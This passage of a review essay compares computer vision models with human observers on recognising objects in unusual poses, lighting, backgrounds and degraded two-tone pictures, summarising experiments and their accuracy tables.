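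The two pruning studies are consistent if CLIP can combine what it has learned from photographs of dogs with what it has learned from drawings of other things. It could then recognise a drawing of a dog without having seen a similar one, but it would still need to train on some drawings. Training on photographs alone does help, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of possible categories. Some of that accuracy may come from renditions that the sorting program wrongly accepted as natural images, since it was designed to be right about 98% of the time when it accepted an image. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

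Neither study tested people, so neither shows how CLIP's need for drawings compares with a person's. A fair comparison would have to account for the many drawings that most people have also seen.

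## Unusual viewpoints and lighting

Noise and blur damage a picture but leave each part of the object where it was. Turning the object has a different effect. When a bicycle turns from side-on to end-on, its round wheels become thin upright bars and one hides the other. Almost every pixel that shows the bicycle changes, although the picture is perfectly clear and the bicycle is the same. Moving a lamp also leaves the object as it was, but it darkens some surfaces, shifts the highlights and casts shadows with edges of their own. (The luminance checkerboard in LAION-C changed brightness too, but in a grid unrelated to the object's form.)

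Training models to handle these changes is also harder. Researchers can easily make millions of noisy training images, because a program can add noise to any photograph. But showing the far side of a photographed object takes either new photographs or a good 3D model of the object, as Abbas and Deny (2022) point out in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*.

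### What very large training sets achieved

Abbas and Deny rendered 3D models of 17 objects, including a jeep, a park bench and a tank, rotating each one in two-degree steps around three axes. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 named correctly more than 90% of the time when the objects were within ten degrees of upright. They then tested 38 networks trained on between one million and 3.6 billion images. The networks' accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower in unusual poses than in upright ones, and 29.5 points lower on average.

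Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large CNN trained on 300 million images, lost the least accuracy. Networks trained on more images generally lost less, while architecture and training method made little difference. But more images did not always help. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion, did no better than Noisy Student, and a much smaller network trained in the same way as Noisy Student only matched many networks trained on 14 million. Noisy Student's training images also included rotated and slanted copies of photographs, although such copies never show the sides of an object that are hidden in the original.

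Networks were less accurate when objects were changed in several ways at once than in only one. For most networks, accuracy on objects that were both rotated and small was close to the product of the accuracies on rotated objects and on small ones. For example, a network that correctly named 80% of rotated objects and 70% of small ones would name about 56% of objects that were both.

The networks did better with real objects than with rendered ones. Their accuracy was on average only 5.2 percentage points lower on frames from videos filmed by people walking round everyday objects than on ordinary photographs. Four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on the video frames as on the photographs. People walking round a chair rarely film it from underneath, so the rendered poses overstate how much everyday changes of viewpoint reduce accuracy.

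### People and models on the same rotated objects

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people, which Abbas and Deny had not done. The researchers rendered 3D models of 51 objects, each from a different ImageNet category, without a background. Each picture came with two possible names, so guessing would score 50%.

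Of the 147 pictures, 51 showed upright objects and 96 showed rotated ones. To choose the rotated pictures, the researchers ran 180 random poses of each object through Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2. They kept one correctly named pose of each object and one misnamed pose of all but six, which the network never misnamed. The wrong answer option was the network's own mistake or, where the network had been right, usually its second-ranked answer.

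Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A mask of flickering coloured squares followed each picture, and participants then took as long as they needed to choose a name. Afterwards, everyone saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took an average of two seconds per picture.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
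| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The vision networks failed because of the viewpoint, not because the pictures were computer-generated. When the objects were within ten degrees of upright, all five networks named at least 91% of them correctly.

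The choice of pictures was unfair to networks, however, because nearly half of the rotated ones were included only because EfficientNet had failed on them, and networks tend to make similar mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues therefore scored the two groups separately. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had named correctly, people with unlimited time were nearly perfect, SWAG scored 82% and the five networks averaged 80%. On the others, the networks averaged 54%, barely above guessing. The researchers report that EfficientNet fails on about one random pose in seven. Weighting the two groups to match that rate would raise the networks' average from 67% to about 76%, still far below the human score, so the selection explains only part of the gap.

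The networks scored about the same as people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds, but they made mistakes on different pictures. All five networks labeled a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches. Most people recognized the stretcher even after seeing it for only 40 milliseconds. Many people could not tell a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks could.

### What people do with more time

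Rotation lowered people's accuracy by 20 points when they saw the image for 40 milliseconds, by 10 points at 150 milliseconds, and not at all when viewing time was unlimited. Ollikka and colleagues infer that recognising an object in an unusual pose requires additional mental processes, which take time. Older experiments support this. In 1985, for example, Pierre Jolicoeur found that people took longer to name drawings of everyday objects the further the drawings were turned from upright.

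The unlimited condition had other advantages besides more time, though. There was no mask, people had already glimpsed the pictures, and the two names were on screen from the start. Knowing the names may have helped, just as hearing the word "chair" helped students find a chair in the 1976 experiment by Rosch and her colleagues. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds does not have this problem, and it still shows a gain of 19 points on rotated objects.

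Those extra 110 milliseconds could help by letting the brain collect more of the same information, which makes a noisy signal clearer, or by giving recurrent processing time to begin. Eye movements probably don't explain this gain, because they take longer to start, but they could contribute when time is unlimited.

The most detailed evidence for recurrence comes from monkeys. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, compared monkeys with AlexNet on 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object. They found 266 pictures that the monkeys recognised much better than AlexNet did, and 149 control pictures on which the two did about equally well. They recorded activity at 424 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys and fitted linear decoders to each 10-millisecond slice of it. For each picture, they noted when the decoder became as accurate as the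 monkeys.

This took 115 milliseconds for the typical control picture and 145 for the typical difficult one. The cells began responding to both equally early, so the delay arose after the signal had reached this part of the brain. AlexNet's internal activity explained 44% of the variation in the early responses but less than 20% in the late ones. When a mask followed the picture, performance was worse on the difficult pictures than on the controls at exposures of up to 167 milliseconds, but equal at 267. This would be expected if the mask cuts off processing that only the difficult pictures need.

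Studies of people are consistent with this. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018) found that information about a picture's category peaked later in people's brain activity when they had less time to see the picture, which they take as a sign of recurrent activity. According to MIT News' *Neural pathway crucial to successful rapid object recognition in primates*, a follow-up by Kar and James DiCarlo found that part of the prefrontal cortex, which has recurrent connections with the visual areas, is critical for recognising the same difficult pictures.

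None of this is specific to viewpoint, since the difficult pictures in the monkey study included cluttered scenes and objects with parts hidden or missing, as well as rotated objects. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly, 2014) argues that feedback matters for degraded pictures, but also cites evidence that the first responses in inferotemporal cortex are enough to identify objects that vary in pose and lighting. The brain may therefore handle moderate rotations in one pass and need recurrence only for the hardest views. A 30-millisecond delay also cannot account for everything people gain between 150 milliseconds and two seconds.

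Machines may not need recurrence even if people rely on it. Kar and colleagues found that feedforward CNNs with more than 20 layers failed on fewer pictures than AlexNet, which has eight, and better predicted the late brain responses. They suggest that the extra layers partly substitute for the brain's repeated passing of signals through the same circuits.

Gemini's scores raise the same possibility, because both versions did almost as well as people with unlimited time while answering in only one or two words. But nobody outside Google knows how they did it. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have trained on more images, or on more rotated objects, than the other models. It may also have trained on pictures of these 3D models, which were available online, or used the two names to reinterpret the picture, as people can. SigLIP scored 14 points higher than SWAG without that last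 ability, since it turns the image into numbers without any information about the names. Being a chat model is not enough to do well, since Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, although it may have fallen that low because answers outside the two options counted as wrong. Testing Gemini on newly made, unpublished objects would at least rule out familiarity with the 3D models.

### Moving the camera and the lights

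Rendered scenes let researchers change one thing at a time. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, used 3D models from 54 categories, with 50 objects in each. They started from eleven trained models, including CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP, and taught them the categories from objects in one standard setting. They then showed the models new objects and varied one factor at a time. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

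| What changed | Only a new final layer trained | Whole model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position in the picture | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Colour of the light | 2.1 | 3.2 |

The fine-tuned models averaged 83% accuracy in the standard setting, so their accuracy fell to about 33% when the pose changed. This loss is larger than Abbas and Deny measured, probably in part because these models had learned the categories from a single pose. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the two smallest losses were small because ordinary training already imitates those changes by shifting and recolouring photographs.

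Training on varied poses helped, but when only some categories were shown that way, the benefit extended to very similar categories and hardly any others. The models apparently learned what particular kinds of object look like from other angles, rather than how rotation changes objects in general.

The small loss from coloured light is not evidence about the effect of the light's direction, which determines the shading and shadows. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) varied both colour and direction in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about half a million pictures of objects from 11 categories, all in the same plain material. For each picture, they randomly chose the camera's position, direction and tilt, and the position, size and colour of one to four lights. The test pictures came from the same ranges as the training pictures, so no view or lighting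 was out-of-distribution.

The networks still made many mistakes. The researchers then took pictures that a network had named correctly and used a search program to look for a nearby camera setting, or a nearby lighting setting, that made it fail:

| Network | Accuracy | Failing camera setting found | Failing lighting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, already trained on other images | 76% | 58% | 36% |
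| CNN designed to tolerate small shifts | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

For the first ResNet-18, the camera settings had to change by only 1.8% of their range on average to cause a mistake, and the lighting by 6.5%. Changes this small are hardly noticeable, but a worst-case search does not measure how often an ordinary small movement causes a mistake. The ResNet-18 also got a quarter of the test pictures wrong, and Madan and colleagues found those mistakes scattered across the whole range of camera settings. A search starting from almost any correct picture was therefore likely to find a failure nearby.

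These networks' failures were scattered across the whole range of views, whereas people have trouble mainly with particular ones, such as upside-down views. A lack of training on certain views cannot explain the failures, because the training set covered the range evenly. Half a million training pictures may be too few, but the search also found failures in CLIP, which was trained on 400 million, when a program slightly shifted the viewpoint of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

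Newer work has extended these tests but has not settled how large the gap in lighting is. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) describes a search for realistic lighting changes that make vision-language models fail, and its examples with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, are again worst cases. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) reports that training on artificially relit images helps, but that networks remain less robust to lighting than people. Camera position remains a serious problem for robots that run on vision-language models. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested such robots in simulated scenes, and *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites its finding that moving the camera cut their success rate from over 90% to below 30%. These may not be failures of recognition, since a robot can recognise a cup and still misjudge where to reach for it.

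### Three-dimensional form

A viewer who inferred an object's 3D shape could recognise it from a side they had never seen. O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested this ability separately from naming in *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*. They showed 200 people a picture of an object and asked which of two other pictures showed the same object. One showed it from a different direction, and the other showed a different object of the same kind, such as another chair, so knowing the category did not help. The researchers counted a network as choosing the picture whose representation was closer to that of the first picture.

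| Observer | Proportion correct |
|---|---|
| People | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 0.73 |
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 0.71 |
| CNNs trained on ImageNet | 0.70 |
| CNNs trained on repainted photographs | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 trained to match views of the same object | 0.86 |
| Light field network | 0.89–0.93 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Training on repainted photographs, which greatly raises shape bias, did not help, but training on several views of each object did. The last two networks learned from about 30,000 3D models, none of which appeared in the test. The ResNet-50 learned to produce similar numbers for two views of the same object. The light field network learned to take one view of an object and draw it from other viewpoints. Versions of both networks that learned from one view at a time scored below 0.60, so the ResNet-50's design was not what had limited its score.

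This skill depended on familiarity with the kind of object. When the researchers left all cars, planes or chairs out of training, the networks did markedly worse on the missing kind. On abstract shapes new to both the networks and the people, the best network scored 0.64 and people scored 0.65, but the network's mistakes overlapped with people's no more than expected by chance.

A model with much broader training has since done better. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a transformer that learns from sets of pictures of the same scene to predict how far away each point is and where the camera stood. The test was a similar matching task that included abstract shapes, scored so that 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant.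 DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's first stage, scored 28.5%. VGGT had no training on the task, but it could process two pictures together, whereas DINOv2 had to process each one alone.

VGGT is feedforward, so Bonnen and colleagues compared human response times with the layer at which each of its answers became correct and stayed correct. People took about 31 milliseconds longer on the same pictures for each additional layer. The correlation was 0.80 for averages over groups of trials, but only 0.16 after accounting for the model's confidence. They caution that some comparisons may be harder for any observer. Still, a single pass through enough layers can match people on a task that took them three to four seconds, so slow human answers do not show that a machine needs recurrence.

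*Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (Fu, Kellman and Lu, 2025) tested people and networks on point clouds, which are sets of up to 1,024 dots scattered over an object's surface. People watched each cloud rotate for three seconds and chose one of ten names, while the networks received the 3D coordinates of every dot. DGCNN, which works somewhat like a CNN, compares each dot with its 20 nearest neighbours. Point Transformer also combines information from neighbouring dots, but it reduces the number of dots from stage to stage, so each remaining dot summarises a larger part of the object.

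With only a fifth of the dots, people named 86.4% of the objects, Point Transformer 87.1% and DGCNN 48.6%. Adding Point Transformer's reduction step to DGCNN raised its score to 82.9%, while removing the transformer's attention mechanism lowered performance only slightly. The reduction step resembles the pooling that Kayyam blames for the loss of shape in CNNs, but here it seems to have helped a network combine local pieces into a whole. A simpler explanation for DGCNN's low score is that, when the dots are sparse, the 20 neighbours it uses for each dot cover about five times the usual area, so even its local measurements differ from those in training.

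Other results from the study do not fit a simple contrast between local and global processing. When Fu and colleagues rebuilt the objects from coarse blocks, which destroys local curves but keeps the overall form, DGCNN scored 74.3% at the coarsest setting and people scored 66.8%. Turning the point clouds upside down lowered everyone's scores, but people stayed ahead of both networks.

Vision-language models still have trouble judging how far an object has rotated. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models could tell whether an object had turned between two pictures 84.2% of the time. When asked roughly how far it had turned, they scored 39.2%, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. Commercial models did better overall but showed the same pattern.

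## Backgrounds and surroundings

Changing the background can change a model's answer even when the object stays the same. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial recognition program photographs of cows. For cows in an alpine pasture, its top labels included "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a picture of cows on a beach, its five top labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another beach picture, its labels included "mammal" but not "cow". A program that responded mainly to the grass would also have answered "cow" for the pasture, so that answer alone doesn't show that the program recognized the animal.

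### How a background becomes evidence

Suppose a network learns from equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. For each photograph of a cow on grass, the training program can make "cow" more probable by strengthening the weights that respond to the animal or the weights that respond to grass. Relying on grass gives the wrong answer for only one cow in twenty, and a network that ignored the animals would still be right 95% of the time.

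Now suppose the network sees a cow on sand, rather small and partly in shadow. Judged by the animal alone, the picture favours "cow" by 3 to 1. But sand was 19 times as common with camels as with cows (95% against 5%). If the network treats the two kinds of evidence as independent, it multiplies them:

odds of cow to camel = 3/1 × 1/19 = 3/19

The probability of "cow" is therefore 3/22, or about 14%. The same animal on grass would have odds of 57 to 1, or 98%.

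The 14% is correct for the training photographs, because 14% of those that show sand and an equally ambiguous animal are cows. It becomes misleading when the network is used elsewhere, such as on a coast where cattle graze by the beach. If cows and camels were equally common on sand there, the correct probability of a cow would be 75%, based on the animal's appearance alone.

An unusual background can lead CLIP to misidentify an object. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports that when CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, it was right about only 42% of spiders pictured against a beach, which is worse than guessing. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of the same birds on land.

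Stronger evidence from the object reduces the problem. If the cow were large and well lit, and its appearance favoured "cow" by 200 to 1, the odds of "cow" would still be more than 10 to 1 when the cow stood on sand. A network can therefore become more robust to backgrounds without learning to ignore them.

### Animals at new camera sites

Beery and her colleagues used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal triggers them, to test the effect of new surroundings. Pictures from one camera share nearly the same background, and each site has its own mix of species, so the background helps to predict the animal.

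They used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 kinds of animal such as bobcats and coyotes. They trained a CNN called Inception-v3 on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on other days at the same sites and on nine new sites:

| Pictures | Errors at familiar sites | Errors at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

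Cropping halved the extra errors at new sites, from 22 percentage points to 11. The rest may come from the strip of background left in each crop, or from differences in lighting, camera and distance. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of sites, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

Researchers have responded in practice by treating finding the animal and naming it as separate steps. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed running a general animal detector first, then training a classifier with a smaller set of labelled pictures from the new region. Researchers still use the 2018 pictures, but for harder tests. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with pictures from the Serengeti to test models across continents, using animals already cropped from their surroundings.

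### Exchanging the backgrounds

Photographs from different camera sites differ in many ways besides background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed only the background, by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto the backgrounds of other photographs. They grouped the photographs into nine broad categories, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. One test set gave each object a background from another picture in its own category, and the other used a background from a random category. Both sets have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of a misleading background.

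Xiao and colleagues measured how much accuracy networks lose when an object is placed on a background from a random category instead of one from its own category. Five networks trained on ImageNet lost 6 to 14 points. ResNet-50 fell from 82.3% to 76.3%, while a ResNet-50 trained only on photographs from the test's nine broad categories fell from 89.9% to 75.6%. Xiao and colleagues found that neither ImageNet's narrower categories nor its larger number of photographs explained much of the ImageNet-trained network's advantage.

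They also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made the network name the background's category instead of the object's. Like the searches for camera positions that cause errors, this measures worst-case rather than typical performance.

Training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs, where the background would have helped. Among the ImageNet networks, those with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs were better at guessing the category from the background alone and less easily misled by a wrong background. We would expect this from the cow example if the networks' evidence from the object had improved faster than their evidence from the background.

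Six years later, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, found that the effect persists and grows with the mismatch. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and inserted other objects. To measure how far an object was from the background's original category, they used the weights with which a classifier's last layer scores each category:

D = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

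Here u and v are the lists of weights for the two categories. D is near 0 if the classifier uses almost the same features for both, and larger if it uses different ones. The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and then averaged them.

All 35 models tested, including CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP, became less accurate as the mismatch between object and background grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the most mismatched pairs than for the closest ones. For some individual backgrounds, accuracy instead rose with the mismatch. These were more often human settings than natural ones, perhaps because fewer kinds of objects are typical of a forest than of a living room.

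When the object was removed entirely, six representative models still picked its category from 1,000 possible answers 13.3% of the time on average. If an object is in its usual place, a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised the object.

### Household objects and cropping

*ObjectNet* is the best-known test that uses real photographs of objects in unusual surroundings. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had 5,982 people photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of 50 object rotations and one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at an angle), so a teapot might lie on its side in a bathroom. The drop of 40 to 45 points in older networks' performance therefore combines the effects of room, rotation and viewpoint.

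The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet also reflects the difficulty of finding the object. Most ObjectNet photographs contain several things, and a network that names the wrong one is marked wrong. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) repeated the test with pictures cropped to the labelled object. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the original study, and 20 to 30 points higher than on whole pictures run through the same code. Recognition of bananas rose from 27% to 70%. The networks still scored well below their ImageNet results.

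Cropping removes some of the background but also makes the object larger, because the program then enlarges the crop to the network's usual input size. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) makes this point about a different set of difficult photographs, where the larger object may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

Much of the original gap has since closed. *DINOv3* (2025) gives results for several vision transformers, each with a new final layer trained on ImageNet:

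| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 80.2% |

On whole photographs, the best three models, SigLIP 2, PEcore and DINOv3, score within about 10 points of their ImageNet results. SigLIP 2 and PEcore trained on images with text, but DINOv3 trained on images alone, so this improvement does not require language.

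Wrong labels account for some of what remains. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) looked at pictures to which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same name, and counted how often that name contradicted the label. Contradictions were more common on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs the team had relabelled by hand. From the excess, they estimate that at least 436 of 18,574 ObjectNet pictures (2.3%) have the wrong label.

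The same team found that cropping has the opposite effect on ImageNet. Their table compares whole photographs with crops of the largest labelled object in each:

| Model | Whole photograph | Largest object only |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.6% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 69.8% |

Removing the surroundings helped older networks on ObjectNet, where objects appear in random surroundings, but it hurts current networks on ImageNet, where the surroundings are typical of the object. Part of the loss on ImageNet comes from stricter scoring, because any labelled object counts as a correct answer for a whole photograph but only one does for a crop. Gemma 4, a general chat model, lost the least accuracy but also had the lowest accuracy on whole photographs.

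### Animals in uncommon settings

CLIP's training photographs have their own regularities, which tests based on ImageNet may miss. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced CounterAnimal, a test built from about 13,000 photographs on iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. The researchers sorted photographs of 45 kinds of animal by background, then used one version of CLIP to find, for each kind, a background on which the model did well and another on which it did badly. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

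| Model | Training images | Easy background | Hard background | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | 400 million from LAION | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's 400 million | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion from LAION | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion, strictly filtered | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
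| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L (a modern CNN) | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. However, they chose the photographs based on the failures of one CLIP model, which other CLIP models are likely to share, and this favours their result. The backgrounds also affected the ImageNet models, and ResNet-50's performance dropped about as much as that of the larger CLIP models. *From What to How* (2025), which collected misleading associations in a different way, found CLIP more robust to them than ordinary linear classifiers.

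The two groups of photographs may also differ in more than their background. For example, the test compares vultures in the sky with vultures in trees. A flying vulture has its wings spread and nothing in front of it, while a perched one has its wings folded and may be partly behind a branch. The model's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 41.8%, but some of the drop could come from the change of pose. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) avoids part of this problem by giving all 33 categories the same set of generated backgrounds, including snow, desert and indoor scenes.

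Among CLIP models, larger ones generally lost less accuracy on unusual backgrounds, as did those trained on carefully filtered images. Training on more images of the same quality made little consistent difference. A larger collection from the web can simply contain more examples of the same pairings, such as polar bears on snow.

### People and context

People use surroundings too, especially when the object is hard to see. Biologists who cannot identify an animal in one camera-trap picture look at the pictures taken just before and after it. When Volkov's team began relabelling ImageNet, their annotators marked objects only a few dozen pixels across, such as a sock on a distant figure, which they could recognise only from context. The team later excluded such objects because the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

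Few experiments compare this with models directly. In the test that let people answer with any word, Kul and Wills used 135 whole ObjectNet photographs and 135 cropped to the object:

| Observer | Whole photograph | Object only |
|---|---|---|
| People, 50 milliseconds | 71% | 83% |
| People, unlimited time | 94% | 96% |
| CoCa | 70% | 75% |

When people saw an image only briefly, cropping helped them more than it helped CoCa. With unlimited time, it hardly helped them at all, which suggests that their main difficulty was finding the object quickly. The setting may also have misled them. People who glimpsed a helmet often called it a ball, bowl, mug or plate. Kul and Wills attribute the confusion with balls and bowls to their similar shape, but suggest that a kitchen-like background may have encouraged "mug" and "plate". They did not test this separately.

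Separating these effects requires scenes in which only the relation between an object and its surroundings changes. In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), Philipp Bomatter and colleagues generated such scenes by computer and tested both people and models on them. The scenes showed household objects floating in the air, among objects they don't normally appear with, or at the wrong size.

Relying on context is sound when the object is unclear and its usual surroundings are still a good guide. A blurred shape beside a keyboard on a desk is probably a mouse, and an observer who ignored the desk would make more mistakes. Relying on context is an error when the object is clear enough to identify without it, or when the link between object and setting came only from how people took or collected the training photographs. The commercial program's failure with the cows on the beach seems to be an error of this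 kind if the cows were as clear to the program as they are to a person. A low score alone cannot establish that they were, because the program may have had only weak evidence of a cow.

### Why the background sometimes wins

The training-image explanation fits these results best. Xiao's two ResNet-50s had the same design but very different sensitivity to backgrounds, and training on random backgrounds nearly removed the effect. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared how much 89 models depended on misleading cues in each category, and found an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Models with different designs therefore tend to have trouble with the same categories, which is what we would expect if the training images were the cause.

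A network's design may still affect how it uses the evidence in an image. An ordinary classifier combines information from the whole picture into one list of numbers, even though most of the picture may be background, such as grass. Bersch and colleagues examined this in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, by checking which category each image patch supported on its own. In some of the images the model misclassified, many patches supported the correct category. That category was among the model's top five in 98.7% of these cases, usually in second place.

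A simple rule could often correct these mistakes. When the top two answers were close, it chose the second if the patches supporting it formed a tighter cluster than those supporting the first. The rule corrected 4,277 mistakes and spoiled 456 correct answers, raising overall accuracy by 5.7 points, though the researchers tuned it on the same pictures they used to test it. But most of the accuracy lost at greater distances came from pictures in which few patches supported the object, and a better way of combining patches would not be enough for those.

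It is harder to tell whether missing category structure plays a part. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance in WordNet instead, they did not find the same steady decline. The effect of backgrounds seems to depend much more on what categories look like to a classifier than on which broader kinds they belong to. A different sort of category knowledge might help more, such as knowing that a cow can walk off the grass but a coral reef cannot leave the sea.

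Faulty tests exaggerate some of the drops, particularly on ObjectNet and CounterAnimal, but do not explain all of them. In Bersch's pictures, the decline with distance remained in all 35 models after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds. It also remained in a separate set of 30,000 pictures after they controlled for visible edges around the pasted object.

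## Whether abstract category knowledge makes recognition robust

Knowing that cows can walk off the grass might help a viewer recognise one on a beach. People often confuse two claims about such knowledge. The first is that people can recognise blurred, dark or unfamiliar pictures partly because they know what different kinds of things are like. The second is that the same knowledge would make a network more robust. The first could be true even if the second is false, for example if a network had the knowledge but did not use it when processing a picture.

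### Hints in words

Two-tone pictures, or Mooney images, are good for testing the claim about people. Every pixel is black or white, which removes texture and many edges. *MooneyMaker* (2026) explains that people often fail to recognise these pictures at first because they can't tell whether an edge belongs to an object or a shadow.

Samaha, Boutonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of meaningfulness on perception*, made 71 such pictures by placing familiar animals and objects on patterned backgrounds, blurring the result and turning it black and white. Ninety people typed what they saw. The researchers then gave other people verbal hints for the harder pictures, but never showed them a clearer version. These are the results for the 15 hard pictures used with every kind of hint:

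| Hint | Correct basic-level names |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| A superordinate name, such as "musical instrument" | 40% |
| A list of 15 basic-level names to choose from | 52% |

Guessing from the list would be right about 7% of the time, so people were combining the names with something they saw. The superordinate hint is harder to interpret, because someone looking for a musical instrument can guess "guitar" without seeing one. In the 1976 experiment by Rosch and her colleagues, students only had to locate an object, and hearing "chair" helped but hearing "furniture" did not. So a broad name may help mainly by ruling out answers, while a basic name also indicates what shape to look for. *Words affect visual perception by activating object shape representations* (2018) tests this idea about shape.

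Samaha and colleagues also used a task in which guessing an object's name could not help. Some students learned what ten two-tone pictures showed, while others looked at the same pictures without learning their meaning. All then judged whether pairs of two-tone pictures were identical. The students who knew the meanings answered faster when both pictures stayed on screen, and more accurately when the pictures appeared briefly, one after the other. Familiarity doesn't explain this, because the other students had seen each picture slightly more often. But the students who knew the meanings had also practised seeing the objects in those particular pictures, so the benefit may not have come from general knowledge alone.

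### Memory of one picture

Biyu He's laboratory at New York University has studied recognition when the hint is a photograph. Two-tone pictures usually stay unrecognisable even after several viewings, but people recognise the object easily once they have seen the matching photograph, and the effect can last for months or even a lifetime. In *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior* (2019), people saw 33 two-tone pictures six times before and six times after the original photographs, with photographs that did not match as a control. *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* (2018) used the same design with 19 people in a brain scanner, to look for effects of seeing the photographs beyond the early visual areas.

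A matching photograph shows both the object's category and exactly where its edges are, so the improvement could come from visual memory of that one image rather than from category knowledge. Showing a different photograph of the same kind of object would help to distinguish these explanations, since it would show the category but not those edges. The verbal hints used by Samaha and colleagues are better evidence that category knowledge helps, because they contained no picture to remember.

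Stored images can help a machine in a similar way. The laboratory's more recent study, *Neural and Computational Mechanisms Underlying One-shot Perceptual Learning in Humans*, examines how seeing an image once can have a lasting effect on what people see. According to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, the researchers built a network with a module that stores information from earlier images and uses it to recognise new ones. After enough training, the network learned from a single viewing much as people do, and better than leading models without such a module. This does not require information about what trumpets have in common or the fact that they are musical instruments.

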